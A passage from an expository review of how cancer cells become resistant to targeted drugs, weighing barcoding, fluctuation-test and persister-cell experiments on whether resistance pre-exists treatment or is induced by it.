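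In a chronic myeloid leukemia line, Bhang and colleagues also found that drug treatment enriched a small pre-existing subpopulation resistant to a kinase inhibitor, the class of drug that includes imatinib. However, *Mechanisms of Acquired Resistance and Tolerance to EGFR Targeted Therapy* reports both pre-existing and therapy-induced resistance in a similar experiment on another lung cancer line.

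Bhang's employer, the drug company Novartis, described the work in *Cancer spies find drug-beating covert cells* as "confirming the existence of rare drug-resistant cells in tumors". That claim goes further than the experiments, which used cell lines. A line grown in the laboratory for years may have more or fewer resistant cells than a patient's tumor, and researchers cannot label the cells in a patient's tumor before treatment.

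### JQ1 and medulloblastoma cells

Feldman and colleagues tested their barcode library on D458, a cell line from medulloblastoma, a brain tumor that occurs mainly in children. They treated the cells with JQ1, a drug that blocks proteins that help switch on growth genes. Earlier work had shown that D458 contains clones with pre-existing resistance to drugs of this type, so the experiment tested the method more than the hypothesis.

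The researchers kept the number of labeled families to about 100,000 and detected 84,014 barcodes before treatment. Five cultures received JQ1 and five received only the solvent. Each started with four million cells, an average of 48 per family, so dividing the cells among the cultures would rarely have left a family of average size out of a culture. They also kept at least four million cells at every transfer to fresh medium. Under JQ1, the number of cells fell and then recovered.

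After 52 days, an average of 1,725 barcodes were enriched in each JQ1 culture, about 2% of the original 84,014. About half of them were enriched in all five cultures. If the 1,725 barcodes in each culture had been a random selection, two cultures would have shared about 35, and practically none would have been enriched in all five.

The cultures without the drug shared fewer than 30% of their barcodes. This is still far more than chance would produce, presumably because some families were larger or grew faster from the start. A calculation that assumes equal families is therefore not a sufficient control. For JQ1, the relevant comparison is between about 50% and somewhat under 30%, a much smaller difference than between 50% and zero.

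Feldman and colleagues therefore also compared each barcode's abundance with and without JQ1. Of 1,788 barcodes, 1,611 (90%) differed significantly between the treated and untreated cultures, compared with only 0.04% when the researchers shuffled the treatment labels. Most of the families that did well under JQ1 thus had an advantage specific to the drug, not merely faster growth than the others.

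### Lung cancer cells in very large flasks

Acar, Nichol and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting evolutionary steering to induce collateral drug sensitivity in cancer*, used the ClonTracer library in HCC827 cells, but with far larger cultures than usual. They reasoned that a small culture often contains no resistant cells when treatment starts, so resistance has to come from a new mutation, which may differ between cultures. Repeated transfers to fresh dishes also lose families at random. As in the Goldie–Coldman model, a larger population is more likely to include resistant cells at the first dose. The design therefore favors pre-existing resistance, and the results provide little evidence about how often new resistance arises in small tumors.

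The team labeled one million cells, grew them to about 120 million and froze them. They later thawed four million, grew these to about 120 million again and divided them equally among eight flasks, each with room for at least 150 million cells. When they simulated the growth and splitting, about 90% of the surviving barcodes reached all eight flasks, and only about 0.01% reached exactly one.

Three flasks received the EGFR inhibitor gefitinib. Three received trametinib, which blocks MEK, a protein that relays the growth signal from EGFR. Two received only the solvent. The doses were high enough to reduce growth by 90%. Most cells died, and the survivors refilled the gefitinib flasks in four weeks and the trametinib flasks in nine, without any transfers.

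Acar and colleagues estimated how fast each family's share grew under the drug as

r = (1/T)ln(f_R/f_0),

where T is the length of treatment and f_R is the barcode's share at the end. For the starting share f_0, they used the higher of its shares in the two untreated flasks. This choice makes it harder for a barcode to count as a winner merely because its family was large. They classed a barcode as resistant to only one drug if r was positive in at least two flasks with that drug and in none with the other. A barcode with a positive r in at least one flask of each kind counted as resistant to both.

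| Group of barcodes | Share before treatment | Average share after gefitinib | Average share after trametinib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant to gefitinib only | 2.4% | 32.8% | no increase |
| Resistant to trametinib only | 0.57% | no increase | 4.2% |
| Resistant to both | 0.91% | 22.4% | 86.1% |

The barcodes resistant only to gefitinib belonged to a MET-amplified subclone, whose cells have extra copies of the MET gene. Researchers already knew that HCC827 contains such cells, so this group served as a check on the method. Its cells carried many different barcodes because the subclone had grown before the team labeled it. Neither group of gefitinib-resistant barcodes dominated the gefitinib flasks. Much of the population there had barcodes outside both groups, including some whose growth the team could not calculate because they were missing from the untreated flasks.

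DNA sequencing independently supported the result for cells resistant to both drugs. Four small mutations had become more common in the trametinib flasks and, to a lesser extent, in the gefitinib flasks. In every sample, including the one taken before treatment, the share of cells with these mutations matched the combined share of the doubly resistant barcodes. The trametinib-resistant cells had also lost copies of CDKN2A, a gene that restrains cell division. The team measured gene activity in individual untreated cells and found some with unusually active MET and others with signs of CDKN2A loss.

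HCC827 cells detach from the flask when they die, so the researchers could also track the families over time by collecting dead cells at each weekly change of medium and sequencing their barcodes. At first the dead cells came from thousands of sensitive families. Later, most came from resistant families, whose cells were both dividing and dying. The families' shares stabilized after about three weeks of gefitinib and six weeks of trametinib, and they changed similarly in each replicate.

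The MET-amplified group made up 2.4% of the population here, but in the ClonTracer experiment on the same cell line, all the winning families together made up about 0.05%. Stocks of a cell line can diverge when laboratories grow them separately, and the two teams defined winners differently, so neither percentage is a reliable guide to how common resistant cells are in lung cancer.

Detection was another limit, since Acar and colleagues labeled a million cells but identified only 2,295 barcodes in the untreated population. They attribute this to the limits of sequencing, but the small amount of DNA may also have contributed. They copied barcodes from 20 nanograms of DNA, the amount in only about 3,000 ordinary human cells. The team classed barcodes that grew in just one flask as possible cases of new resistance, but some may have been present in other flasks at undetectable levels.

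### What a recurring barcode proves

If the same barcode is enriched in every treated flask, and neither its family's size nor the inserted virus explains this, its cells inherited an advantage from before the split. Like the jackpot cultures in Luria and Delbrück's 1943 experiment, this is evidence against survival by luck alone, but it does not show whether the family was already resistant or only predisposed to become so. A drug that reliably made predisposed cells resistant would enrich the same barcodes in every flask, even though the resistance was therapy-induced.

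Vander Velde, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Resistance to targeted therapies as a multifactorial, gradual adaptation*, found such a case of incomplete resistance. They barcoded cells from H3122, a lung cancer line that depends on an abnormal form of the growth-signaling enzyme ALK, and let them multiply about a hundredfold. They then treated four replicate cultures with each of three ALK inhibitors for four weeks. Mostly the same barcodes increased in replicates given the same drug, but the barcodes that increased under different drugs overlapped much less.

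Yet the untreated cells showed no sign of full resistance. In an ALK inhibitor, samples of up to 10,000 of them formed only microscopic colonies within ten days. Given ten weeks, between one cell in 660 and one in 338 founded a vigorous resistant colony. A sample of 10,000 should therefore have included 15 to 30 such cells, but none could grow fast in the drug at first. Surviving cells formed gradually larger colonies the longer they had been exposed to a drug. Simulations fit the data better when cells gained resistance in many small steps than when a single change made them fully resistant. The families had some advantage before treatment, but they developed most of their resistance during it. A fully resistant group making up less than 0.01% of cells could still have escaped notice.

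Surviving cells may not end up resistant, even when the same barcodes recur. In *Treatment scheduling effects on the evolution of drug resistance*, Patwardhan, Marczyk and colleagues (2021) gave labeled breast cancer cells two three-day courses of navitoclax, a drug that helps trigger cell death, with ten days of recovery after each. Barcodes present at all three sampling times made up about 40% of the population before treatment and 93% after the second course. The researchers describe these families as pre-existing resistant clones. But the dose they used kills 90% of cells in three days, so even if every survivor came from these families, about three-quarters of their cells would have died. After the first recovery, the population was also as sensitive to navitoclax as untreated cells.

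That evidence fits tolerance better than resistance. It is also weak evidence that the same cell families survive in each replicate, because the researchers merged their replicates and left out barcodes found in only one replicate. We would expect such barcodes if cells had survived at random.

Similar outcomes for a family across replicates also don't show whether the inherited difference is genetic. Barcodes record ancestry, so a mutation and a lasting pattern of gene activity can produce the same result. In Schaff and colleagues' experiment, families tended to have similar outcomes in replicate cultures after about six doublings, and later measurements linked their survival to gene activity before treatment. Acar and colleagues had to examine the cells' DNA as well as the barcodes to identify genetic differences.

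The length of the expansion before the split determines which inherited states an experiment can detect. If a state lasts only three divisions and the families go through six doublings, relatives in different flasks will usually no longer share it. Survival will then look random, even if each surviving cell was already in a protective state when the drug was added. *Mechanisms of Acquired Resistance and Tolerance to EGFR Targeted Therapy* describes lung cancer cells that survived combined EGFR and MEK inhibitors apparently at random. This pattern is evidence against a long-lasting inherited advantage, but it does not by itself show that the drug created the surviving state.

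One way to find out whether a surviving family was already resistant is to test relatives that never encountered the drug. To make this possible, Feldman and colleagues designed each barcode to also work as a guide for Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA. When the researchers add Cas9 and a reporter gene containing the matching sequence, the cut can switch on a fluorescent protein in cells of the chosen family, which lets them sort out those cells alive.

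The researchers tested this retrieval method on a mixture of HeLa cells, a common laboratory line, in which 2% had an added gene for resistance to the toxic antibiotic hygromycin. After identifying the barcodes that became more common under hygromycin, they retrieved untreated members of the same families from a frozen sample. With one exception, the lines grown from single retrieved cells were resistant or sensitive as expected from their barcodes. The method worked for a family as rare as one cell in 1,883 but failed for one at about one in 140,000. In the medulloblastoma line, they retrieved a family that had grown well without the drug but none that had survived JQ1, so they did not test whether the survivors' untreated relatives were already resistant.

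## Cells predisposed to resistance before treatment

Predisposed cells are not yet resistant but are more likely than others to become so. Luria and Delbrück's 1943 hypothesis of such cells assumed that an earlier mutation predisposed them. In some tumors, however, the predisposed cells have the same DNA sequence as the others and differ only in which genes are active. Their descendants keep this pattern of gene activity for several divisions and then lose it, unless treatment starts first.

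Most of the evidence comes from WM989, a melanoma line with a mutation in BRAF, which encodes a growth-signaling protein. Vemurafenib and dabrafenib block the mutant protein and stop or kill nearly all the cells, but about one cell in 2,000 grows into a resistant colony. Researchers who study this line call such cells "primed" or "pre-resistant".

### Inheritance without a mutation

When a cell divides, its daughters receive its proteins and RNA as well as its DNA. If one of those proteins switches on its own gene, the daughters go on making it. Epigenetic marks on the gene provide a second kind of memory, as Li, Ravindran and colleagues (2026) explain in *AP-1 mediates cellular adaptation and memory formation*. Cells can lose either kind of memory. For example, if the protein level happens to fall too low, the gene switches off and the cell returns to its usual state.

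Gene-expression memory is common. *Gene-expression memory-based prediction of cell lineages from scRNA-seq datasets* reports that about 20% of active genes keep particularly stable expression levels across cell divisions, so closely related cells resemble one another more than random cells do.

Harmange, Reyes Hueros and colleagues (2023), in *Disrupting cellular memory to overcome drug resistance*, studied how long the predisposed state lasts in WM989. They barcoded untreated cells, let them double about four times and then measured gene activity in individual cells. If a family of cells with the same barcode contained both states, some of its members must have switched. The team estimated that predisposed cells return to the ordinary state about once every 5 to 8 divisions, while ordinary cells become predisposed once every 135 to 233. Predisposed cells also divided about half as fast.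 About 2% of cells were predisposed at any time, but only one in 2,000 cells founds a resistant colony, so most predisposed cells do not become resistant.

### The melanoma fluctuation test

Shaffer, Dunagin and colleagues (2017), in *Rare cell variability and drug-induced reprogramming*, used a fluctuation test to find out whether a permanent change before treatment could explain the resistant colonies. They grew one WM989 cell into a group of 100 to 200, which minimized genetic differences, and started separate cultures from single cells in that group, 43 in one run and 29 in another. After about 20 doublings, each culture had roughly a million cells. The team plated 600,000 cells from each, added vemurafenib a day later and counted resistant colonies until no new ones appeared.

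If permanent mutations caused the resistance, at least one of the 43 cultures should have had several times as many colonies as the average. At one colony per 2,000 cells, a culture should give about 300 colonies. For mutations to produce that many over 20 doublings, each new cell would need about a 1 in 40,000 chance of mutating. The 43 cultures together would have made about 44,000 new cells by the ninth doubling, so we would expect about one mutation by then. After eleven more doublings, that mutant would have 2,048 descendants, about 1,200 of them on the plates.

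Shaffer and colleagues found no such jackpot. Singh and Saint-Antoine (2023) report in *Probing transient memory of cellular states using single-cell lineages* that the variance in colony counts was about 10 to 25 times the mean, orders of magnitude below what the mutation model predicts. For an average of 300 colonies, this would be a standard deviation of 55 to 87. Shaffer and colleagues also simulated the mutation model 10,000 times at each of several mutation rates. The real counts were very unlikely under that model (p = 0.0005 and 0.0012 for the two runs). The evidence was weaker in 20 cultures of a second melanoma line (p = 0.04). Some cultures grew or attached to the plates better than others, which increased the variance, making the mutation model harder to reject.

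The counts still varied more than expected under a Poisson distribution, perhaps because of this uneven growth and plating. A state that cells inherit only briefly would also raise the variance without producing a jackpot. For example, a cell might become predisposed at the ninth doubling, with each daughter having a one-in-six chance of leaving the state at every division. After eleven more doublings, an average of 276 descendants would still be predisposed, compared with 2,048 for a permanent mutation. If predisposed cells also divided half as fast, the average would fall to about 17.

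Shaffer and colleagues also found no new mutations when they sequenced the DNA of 119 cancer-related genes in two resistant subclones. This left the rest of the genome unchecked, but Li and colleagues cite later whole-genome sequencing of several untreated and resistant clones that found no genetic basis for the resistance.

Shaffer and colleagues then found that in untreated cultures, between one cell in 50 and one in 500 had very high activity of genes typical of resistant cells, such as EGFR. The team isolated the cells with the most EGFR protein, at most the top 0.2%, and treated them with vemurafenib. These cells produced about eight times as many resistant colonies as unsorted cells. Cells with high levels of both EGFR and another receptor, NGFR, produced 36 colonies, compared with 11 or 12 for cells high in only one and 2 for cells high in neither.

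When sorted cells grew without the drug for a week before treatment, their advantage over unsorted cells fell from 13-fold to 1.2-fold. That is faster than the estimate of 5 to 8 divisions implies, since WM989 cells double only two or three times in a week. Slow division and switching together should have reduced the advantage only to about a third of its original size. But the 13-fold figure had an error of about 11, so the experiment shows that the advantage fades but doesn't give a good estimate of how fast.

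### Tracing colonies back with Rewind

Sorting cells by EGFR requires knowing in advance that EGFR matters. *Variability within rare cell states enables multiple paths towards drug resistance* (Emert, Cote and colleagues, 2021) introduced Rewind, a method that starts from the resistant colonies instead. It uses barcodes that cells copy into RNA, so a fluorescent probe can find cells with a chosen barcode.

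The team barcoded about 200,000 WM989 cells, let them double about four times, then split them in half so that most families had members in both halves. They chemically fixed one half to preserve the cells as they were before treatment, and gave the other half vemurafenib for three weeks. They then sequenced the barcodes of the resistant colonies, made probes for 60 of those barcodes and used the probes to pick out the colonies' untreated relatives in the fixed half. About 48% of the barcode sequences from the selected cells matched the 60 targets, compared with about 0.03% before selection.

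Rewind works only if related cells are still in the same state after four doublings. To check this, Emert and colleagues treated both halves of another barcoded culture after four or five doublings. Largely the same barcodes survived in both, so the state lasts at least that long in many cell families.

The untreated relatives had more than twice the usual activity of the receptor genes EGFR, NGFR and AXL. They also differed in nearly 200 genes that no one had linked to predisposition, including ITGA3, which helps cells attach to their surroundings. When the team sorted fresh cells by ITGA3 protein, the 0.5% with the most produced ten times as many resistant colonies as the rest. Yet most cells with a high level of any single marker still died under the drug. Combinations of markers were more informative. In one experiment, about 87% of the relatives had high activity in at least four of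 seven markers.

Emert and colleagues also measured phosphorylated ERK, the active form of a protein that relays the growth signal from BRAF. Before treatment, its level was about the same in predisposed and ordinary cells. After 24 hours of vemurafenib, it averaged 40% higher in the predisposed cells, which may help them keep dividing. At least this part of their advantage therefore appeared only during treatment.

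Rewind can show how the survivors' relatives differed from other cells, but it cannot test whether they could already grow in the drug, because fixing kills them. Feldman and colleagues' CloneSifter can test this.

### One pool of cells, six treatments

Schaff and colleagues tested whether the same WM989 families survive different treatments. They used dabrafenib and trametinib, which blocks a later step in the same signaling pathway; the chemotherapy drugs cisplatin and doxorubicin; cobalt chloride, which mimics a lack of oxygen; and acidic medium. They barcoded 350,000 cells, let them double about six times, to about 23 million, and divided them among twelve cultures, two for each treatment. Each culture received about 1.9 million cells, or five per family on average.

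After four weeks, the researchers ranked the surviving families by size. Under every treatment, a family in the top tenth of one culture was significantly more likely to be in the top tenth of the duplicate culture. The top tenths also overlapped more than expected by chance for every pair of treatments, most of all for dabrafenib and trametinib. For each treatment, between 20% and 40% of the top families were in the top tenth for that treatment only. Eleven families were in the top tenth for all six treatments.

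The top tenth for each treatment contained roughly 500 to 1,000 families, out of 17,593 detected under at least one treatment. If each treatment had favored a random 1,000, about 0.0006 families would be expected in all six groups, so chance cannot explain the 11. Family size before treatment might explain part of the overlap, but the team treated all twelve cultures, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of predisposition.

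A second experiment, with 200,000 barcoded cells and about five doublings, did include a sample from before treatment. Family size before treatment hardly predicted size afterward under trametinib or dabrafenib but strongly predicted it in acid. The other treatments fell in between, with correlations of 0.30 for cisplatin, 0.41 for cobalt chloride and 0.58 for doxorubicin. Agreement between duplicates is therefore good evidence of an inherited advantage under dabrafenib and trametinib but much weaker evidence of one in acid. When the team filmed cells under each treatment, only those in acid grew continuously, without a period in which most died, so it is doubtful that survival in acid counts as resistance.

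To find out what distinguished the survivors, Schaff and colleagues traced the five largest families under each treatment back to their untreated relatives. The gene for CD44, a surface protein, had been unusually active in families that later survived dabrafenib, trametinib or cobalt chloride. The team then sorted fresh cells by CD44 level and treated them for a month. Cells with high CD44 were significantly more resistant to the same three treatments, while cells with low CD44 were more resistant to doxorubicin.

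CD44 was no longer among the shared genes when the team used the ten largest families instead of the five largest. The sorting experiment is better evidence because it did not depend on the number of families used. However, CD44 may not cause the resistance, since a peptide that interferes with it did not consistently make cells more sensitive to dabrafenib.

### How much resistance the marked cells explain

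Markers such as CD44 and ITGA3 identify cells that are more likely to form resistant colonies, but most resistant colonies seem to come from other cells. If the 0.5% of cells with the most ITGA3 are ten times as likely as the rest to found a resistant colony, they account for only about 5% of these colonies. Harmange and colleagues found 5.5 times as many resistant cells among the 2% of cells with the most NT5E, another marker, as among cells with little of it. By the same calculation, that 2% would supply about a tenth of the resistant cells.

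Schaff and colleagues found a similar pattern among the 100 largest families under dabrafenib. Nine had started in a state with high CD44 and other known resistance markers, while the other 91 had looked like ordinary pigment-type melanoma cells. The nine grew much more relative to their starting share of the population, from a combined 0.4% to 13.3%, while the 91 went from 18.0% to 28.8%. The two groups also differed in gene activity once they were resistant.

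This is hard to reconcile with Emert and colleagues' finding that 87% of survivors' relatives had several active markers. The studies used different BRAF inhibitors and different methods to choose which families to trace, so they may have examined different kinds of survivors. The 91 families may also have had a predisposition that the known markers do not detect, or they may have had more cells and therefore more chances for one to survive.

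Harmange and colleagues tested whether the marked state contributes to resistance by changing the number of cells in it before treatment. Five days of a drug that blocks PI3K, another signaling protein, reduced the predisposed share from 2.0% to 0.3%. The team then removed this drug and treated the cells with BRAF and MEK inhibitors for four weeks. The pretreatment reduced the number of resistant cells by 57%, or by 36% after correcting for the number of cells present when the main treatment began. The growth factor TGF-β1 instead raised the predisposed share to 19% and, after the same correction, increased resistance 2.8-fold.

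Both results suggest that the state contributes to resistance, though the PI3K inhibitor could also have affected the cells in other ways. In both cases, resistance changed much less than the number of marked cells did. We would expect this if much of the resistance comes from unmarked cells, or if cells enter and leave the state again after the pretreatment ends.

Harmange and colleagues found cells with similar gene activity outside the culture dish, in WM989 tumors grown in mice and in five of seven patient samples. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Clonal dynamics shaped by diverse drug-tolerant persister states in melanoma resistance* that, in another melanoma taken from a patient and grown in mice, small subpopulations present before treatment gave rise to the drug-tolerant cells. Neither result shows how often predisposed cells cause relapse in patients.

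### Measuring how long the state lasts

The seemingly conflicting results of the melanoma experiments both make sense if the resistance-prone state lasts for several divisions. The same families of cells survive in separate cultures when treated after four to six doublings, but after twenty doublings there are no jackpots, meaning cultures with unusually many resistant cells. Varying the delay before treatment is a way to measure how long the state lasts.

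Suppose that cells enter the predisposed state at rate k1 and leave it at rate k2, and that cells in both states grow equally fast. The predisposed share of the population then settles at f = k1/(k1 + k2). A family founded by a predisposed cell starts at 100% and declines toward f, while any other family starts at zero and rises toward f. Singh and Saint-Antoine give the resulting variation between families as

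CV² = ((1 − f)/f)e^(−2(k1 + k2)t),

where t is the time since the families began, and CV is the standard deviation of the predisposed share divided by its mean. An experimenter who measures the variation after two different delays can calculate k1 + k2 from how much it has fallen. The average share gives f, and the two results together give both rates. Some variation comes from the measurement itself, which the experimenter can estimate from random samples of a single culture and subtract.

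Applying this formula to Shaffer and colleagues' counts gave a duration of roughly five to eight generations, close to Harmange and colleagues' estimate from barcodes. But the formula ignores chance differences in when cells divide and switch, so it predicts too little variation. Fitting it to real data therefore tends to overestimate how long the state lasts.

The table shows how the delay affects a barcoding experiment for a family founded by a predisposed cell, assuming that each culture receives five family members at random, every predisposed cell survives, and no new cells enter the predisposed state.

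| Doublings before the split | Chance that a culture receives a predisposed member, if one cell in six leaves the state per division | The same chance, if half leave per division |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 49% |
| 6 | 87% | 8% |
| 12 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 12% | practically 0% |

If treatment began after six doublings, as it did for Schaff and colleagues, the longer-lasting state would make the same families survive repeatedly, while survival in the shorter-lived state would look random. Treating the cells after two or three doublings would reveal the difference, but each family would then have few members to divide among cultures.

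In *Inheritable cell-states shape drug-persister correlations and population dynamics in cancer cells*, Iyer, Alva and colleagues (2025) analyzed films of colon cancer and bone cancer cells before and during cisplatin treatment. Related colon cancer cells tended to share the same fate, which suggested that cells inherit a short-lived state that lasts at least two or three generations. In the model that fit best, a cell had a 91% chance of dying if it was in the sensitive state and a 35% chance if it was in the predisposed state. A model in which all cells were alike before treatment could not explain why relatives shared a fate, and one in which only sensitive cells died could not explain why higher doses killed more cells.

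Iyer and colleagues then added barcodes to their simulation. Because cells switched states as they multiplied, most barcodes were present in both sensitive cells and cells predisposed to resistance by the time of treatment. The drug killed most of the sensitive cells but eliminated few barcodes, so barcode diversity changed little. Survival in this simulation depended largely on the cells' states before treatment, although some researchers have taken unchanged diversity as a sign that the drug determines which cells survive.

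### Whether the resistance is pre-existing or therapy-induced

Some of these melanoma cells are predisposed to resistance before treatment, but most of the evidence indicates that lasting resistance develops only after treatment begins. Predisposed cells lose their advantage if they grow without the drug. Li and colleagues report that fully resistant colonies stay resistant for months in culture.

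Gene activity also changes greatly during treatment. Shaffer and colleagues identified 1,456 genes that are more active in resistant WM989 cells than in untreated ones. In untreated cells with high EGFR, only 72 of these were near their level in resistant cells. After a week of vemurafenib, 600 reached at least 80% of that level, and after four weeks 966 did. Selection could explain some of this change, if the few EGFR-high cells that already had the most resistance genes active outgrew the others. But APCDD1 was highly active in resistant cells and in none of the untreated cells the team examined, which suggests that individual cells changed.

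Li and colleagues separated selection from change more directly by varying the dose of trametinib they gave WM989 cells over four weeks. A low dose left an average of 67.6 resistant colonies, and a dose five times as high left 20.6. If the drug only selected cells that were already resistant, two weeks at the low dose followed by two at the high dose should also have left about 20 colonies, but it left 59.3. About 39 colonies had therefore become able to survive the high dose during their time at the low one. When the team filmed a colony after the switch, nearly all its cells survived and resumed dividing after a day or two, which suggests that the higher count was not due to a few highly resistant cells within each colony.

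Some cells may still have been able to withstand the high dose from the beginning. In Shaffer and colleagues' films, one of two sister cells sometimes stopped dividing in vemurafenib while the other kept dividing and founded a resistant colony. If the relatives of the colony's founder could have done the same, the family was already resistant under a definition that doesn't require resistance to last for a minimum time. Without the drug, however, the family's descendants would have lost this ability within several divisions, too soon to affect a relapse months later.

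The lasting resistance is therapy-induced, because without the drug most predisposed cells would have returned to the ordinary state. But some cells were more likely than others to acquire it, depending on their state when treatment began, so neither "pre-existing" nor "induced" alone describes the whole process.

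## Resistance that treatment brings about

A drug can cause resistance by switching ordinary cells into a tolerant state, from which resistant cells later emerge. It can also make surviving cells mutate faster, even if it doesn't damage their DNA directly. Other drugs do damage DNA directly, and cells then make errors when they copy or repair it.

Cells usually switch to a drug-tolerant state before stably resistant clones appear. *Pre-Adaptive States and Evolutionary Trajectories in Breast Cancer Drug Resistance* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) places the first measurable changes in DNA packaging one to three days after exposure. In culture, the tolerant state takes one to three weeks to establish itself, typically in fewer than 5% of cells. Stably resistant clones generally take months to appear.

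Resistance that develops after tolerance is therapy-induced if the drug raises the mutation rate or if the tolerant state itself becomes lasting and heritable, as seems to happen in the melanoma colonies. Tolerance alone is not enough, because a persister may mutate no faster than an untreated cell.

### Whether persisters exist before the first dose

In a 2022 paper, *A modified fluctuation-test framework characterizes the population dynamics and mutation rate*, a team in Turin and Milan measured both switching and mutation in colorectal cancer cells. They used DiFi cells, which are sensitive to cetuximab, and WiDr cells, which have a BRAF mutation and are sensitive to cetuximab combined with dabrafenib. They grew each population from a single cell to reduce the chance that it contained resistant cells at the start.

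Under a constant dose, the number of living cells fell quickly and then slowly, which is the bend that persisters produce. The team's model has sensitive cells, X, and persisters, Z:

dX/dt = (B − D)X − λX

dZ/dt = λX − D_p Z

B and D are the rates at which sensitive cells divide and die under the drug, λ is the rate at which they become persisters, and D_p is the persisters' slower death rate. The model also allows for a share of persisters, f0, that existed before treatment.

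A single killing curve cannot show whether the persisters existed before treatment. Suppose that sensitive cells are lost, through death or switching, at a total rate of 1 per day and that persisters never die. If 1% of the cells are persisters at the start and no sensitive cells switch, the curve levels off at 1%. If there are no persisters at the start and sensitive cells switch at a rate λ of 0.01 per day, the curve is identical. Curves at several doses are more informative because the initial persister fraction, f0, is the same at every dose, while the rates of killing and switching can vary.

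The team fitted the model to curves at many doses, and the fit was best when f0, the share of persisters before treatment, was zero. Even a share of 10% fitted badly. Two standard criteria for comparing models, which penalize extra parameters, also favored leaving f0 out. Persisters are rare, so ruling out 10% would mean little by itself, but the team's upper limit for f0 was also far below the share of cells that eventually became persisters. A few persisters may have existed before treatment, but most must have switched after it began.

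A second experiment used the reasoning of the fluctuation test. The team treated more than 400 wells for three weeks and estimated the number of survivors in each from its ATP, a molecule that living cells use to carry energy. The estimated counts fit a Poisson distribution, as expected if cells switched independently after exposure.

Heritable persistence that arose while the wells were growing would have produced more variation, though no large jackpots. Each well grew from 500 or 1,000 cells to between 10,000 and 20,000, about four or five doublings, so by Baake's formula the variance would be roughly four to six times the mean. A tolerant state that cells enter before treatment but do not pass on would still give a Poisson distribution, so the killing curves are better evidence against it. The team acknowledges that nobody has directly observed a cell making the switch.

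### Counting resistant colonies twice

To measure mutation rates, the team prepared 1,920 wells per cell line and let the cells in each well multiply to about 20,000 without the drug. They then applied a constant dose for more than ten weeks. A few wells had resistant colonies within four weeks, which the team attributed to mutations that arose before treatment. In most of the others, only persisters survived. Colonies began to appear in some of these wells after 10 to 11 weeks, and the team attributed them to mutations in persisters.

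As in the original fluctuation test, the share of wells without a colony gives the average number of mutations per well, m, through p0 = e^(−m). Here m counts only mutants whose clones survive, since a new mutant may die before it multiplies. The mutation rate μ then follows from

m = μ ∫ N(t)ψ(T − t) dt,

where N(t) is the number of cells that could mutate at time t, and ψ is the chance that a mutant's clone survives from then until time T. For the ordinary rate, N counts sensitive cells during growth and T is the start of treatment. For the persister rate, N counts persisters and the integral covers the time under the drug.

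Apart from ψ, the integral is the number of cell-days, so 100 cells that live for ten days contribute 1,000. The following numbers are invented and leave out clones that die out.

| | Before treatment | During treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-days per well | 38,000 | 14,000 (200 persisters for 70 days) |
| Wells with a colony | 5% | 20% |
| Mutations per well, m | 0.051 | 0.223 |
| Mutations per million cell-days | 1.35 | 16 |

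In this example, persisters mutate about 12 times as fast as untreated cells. In the real experiments, the increase was 7- to 50-fold. The team repeated the experiment for each cell line and confirmed the result in a second population grown from another single cell of each line. They also tested their method on 100 simulated experiments with known mutation rates, and its estimates were close to the true rates.

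If the ordinary rate would have applied without the drug, a sevenfold increase means that six in seven of the resistant cells arising from persisters exist because of the drug. For a 50-fold increase, the share is 49 in 50.

However, the increase in mutation rate applies to each surviving cell, and treatment leaves far fewer cells. If 1% of a population survives and mutates 50 times as fast, it produces half as many new mutants per day as the whole population did before treatment. The drug can therefore cause most of the resistance that arises during treatment while reducing the total number of new resistant cells.

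The estimated increase in mutation rate is conservative for two reasons. The team calculated mutations per day, but only 0.2–2.5% of persisters were slowly replicating, so the increase per division would be larger. They also seeded one to two million cells per experiment, and some may already have been resistant. Colonies from those cells would raise the estimate of the ordinary mutation rate and make the drug's effect look smaller.

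### How a drug can raise the mutation rate without damaging DNA

Cetuximab and dabrafenib interfere with growth signals and do not damage DNA directly. In *Adaptive mutability of colorectal cancers in response to targeted therapies* (2019), Russo, Crisafulli and colleagues suggested an explanation for the drugs' effect. In DiFi and WiDr cells, treatment reduced the activity of genes that correct mismatched bases and repair broken DNA. It also reduced the activity of two accurate DNA-copying enzymes and raised that of several error-prone ones. These changes disappeared when the researchers removed the drug.

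The researchers tested repair directly by giving cells a small ring of DNA that contained a mismatch. Treated cells repaired it about as poorly as a cell line that lacks mismatch repair. They also inserted the gene for a light-producing enzyme behind a repetitive stretch of DNA that put the gene out of frame, so cells could not read it correctly. A copying slip in the repeat could restore the frame, and treated cells produced increasing amounts of light.

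Silencing the genes for EGFR or BRAF also reduced repair, so the cause was probably the loss of the growth signal rather than a side effect of the drugs. Slower growth does not seem to explain it, because starving the cells of nutrients stopped their division without the same effect. Treatment also increased reactive oxygen molecules, which can damage DNA. An antioxidant partly reduced the damage and delayed resistance, but it did not restore the activity of the repair genes.

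REV1, one of the error-prone enzymes, helps cells copy past damaged DNA but makes more mistakes. In 2022 the team added a REV1 inhibitor to the treatment of DiFi, WiDr and a third line, JVE207, starting with about five million cells per condition. The inhibitor delayed or prevented resistance, but the experiment was done only once per cell line. The inhibitor may also have killed more persisters, leaving fewer cells that could mutate, so fewer or later resistant colonies do not prove that it lowered the mutation rate.

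Lung cancer cells may mutate faster through a different enzyme, APOBEC3A, which changes bases in DNA. Isozaki, Sakhtemani and colleagues (2023) studied its role in persisters in *Therapy-induced APOBEC3A drives evolution of persistent cancer cells*. According to Ludwig Cancer Research (2023), deleting APOBEC3A reduced the number of mutations in these cells and delayed resistance. This is better evidence for a change in mutation than the REV1 experiment, because the researchers measured mutations as well as the time to resistance. But the delay may have a second cause, since Garcia, Becerra and colleagues (2025) found in *APOBEC3 Activity Promotes the Survival and Evolution of Drug-Tolerant Persister Cells* that APOBEC3 enzymes also help persisters survive.

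### Objections to the measured increase

The two-step test counts colonies, so its "mutation rate" is the rate at which cells acquire lasting resistance by any mechanism. A persister that became resistant through a stable change in gene activity would count as a mutant. The team did find genetic changes in the RAS–MEK growth-signal pathway in resistant clones from persisters, including single-base mutations and altered gene copy numbers. This does not show how many of the other colonies had changed genetically.

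Sequencing provides more direct evidence that persisters acquire mutations. *DNA fragmentation factor B suppresses interferon to enable cancer persister cell regrowth* reports various new mutations in melanoma cells after seven weeks of dabrafenib and trametinib. Cells without DFFB, an enzyme that cuts DNA during cell death, acquired fewer than half as many. Removing DFFB also reduced mutations, though by less, in lung cancer cells treated with erlotinib for ten weeks. The lung cells did not show the changes in repair genes and DNA-copying enzymes seen in colorectal cells, so the 2019 explanation does not apply to all persisters.

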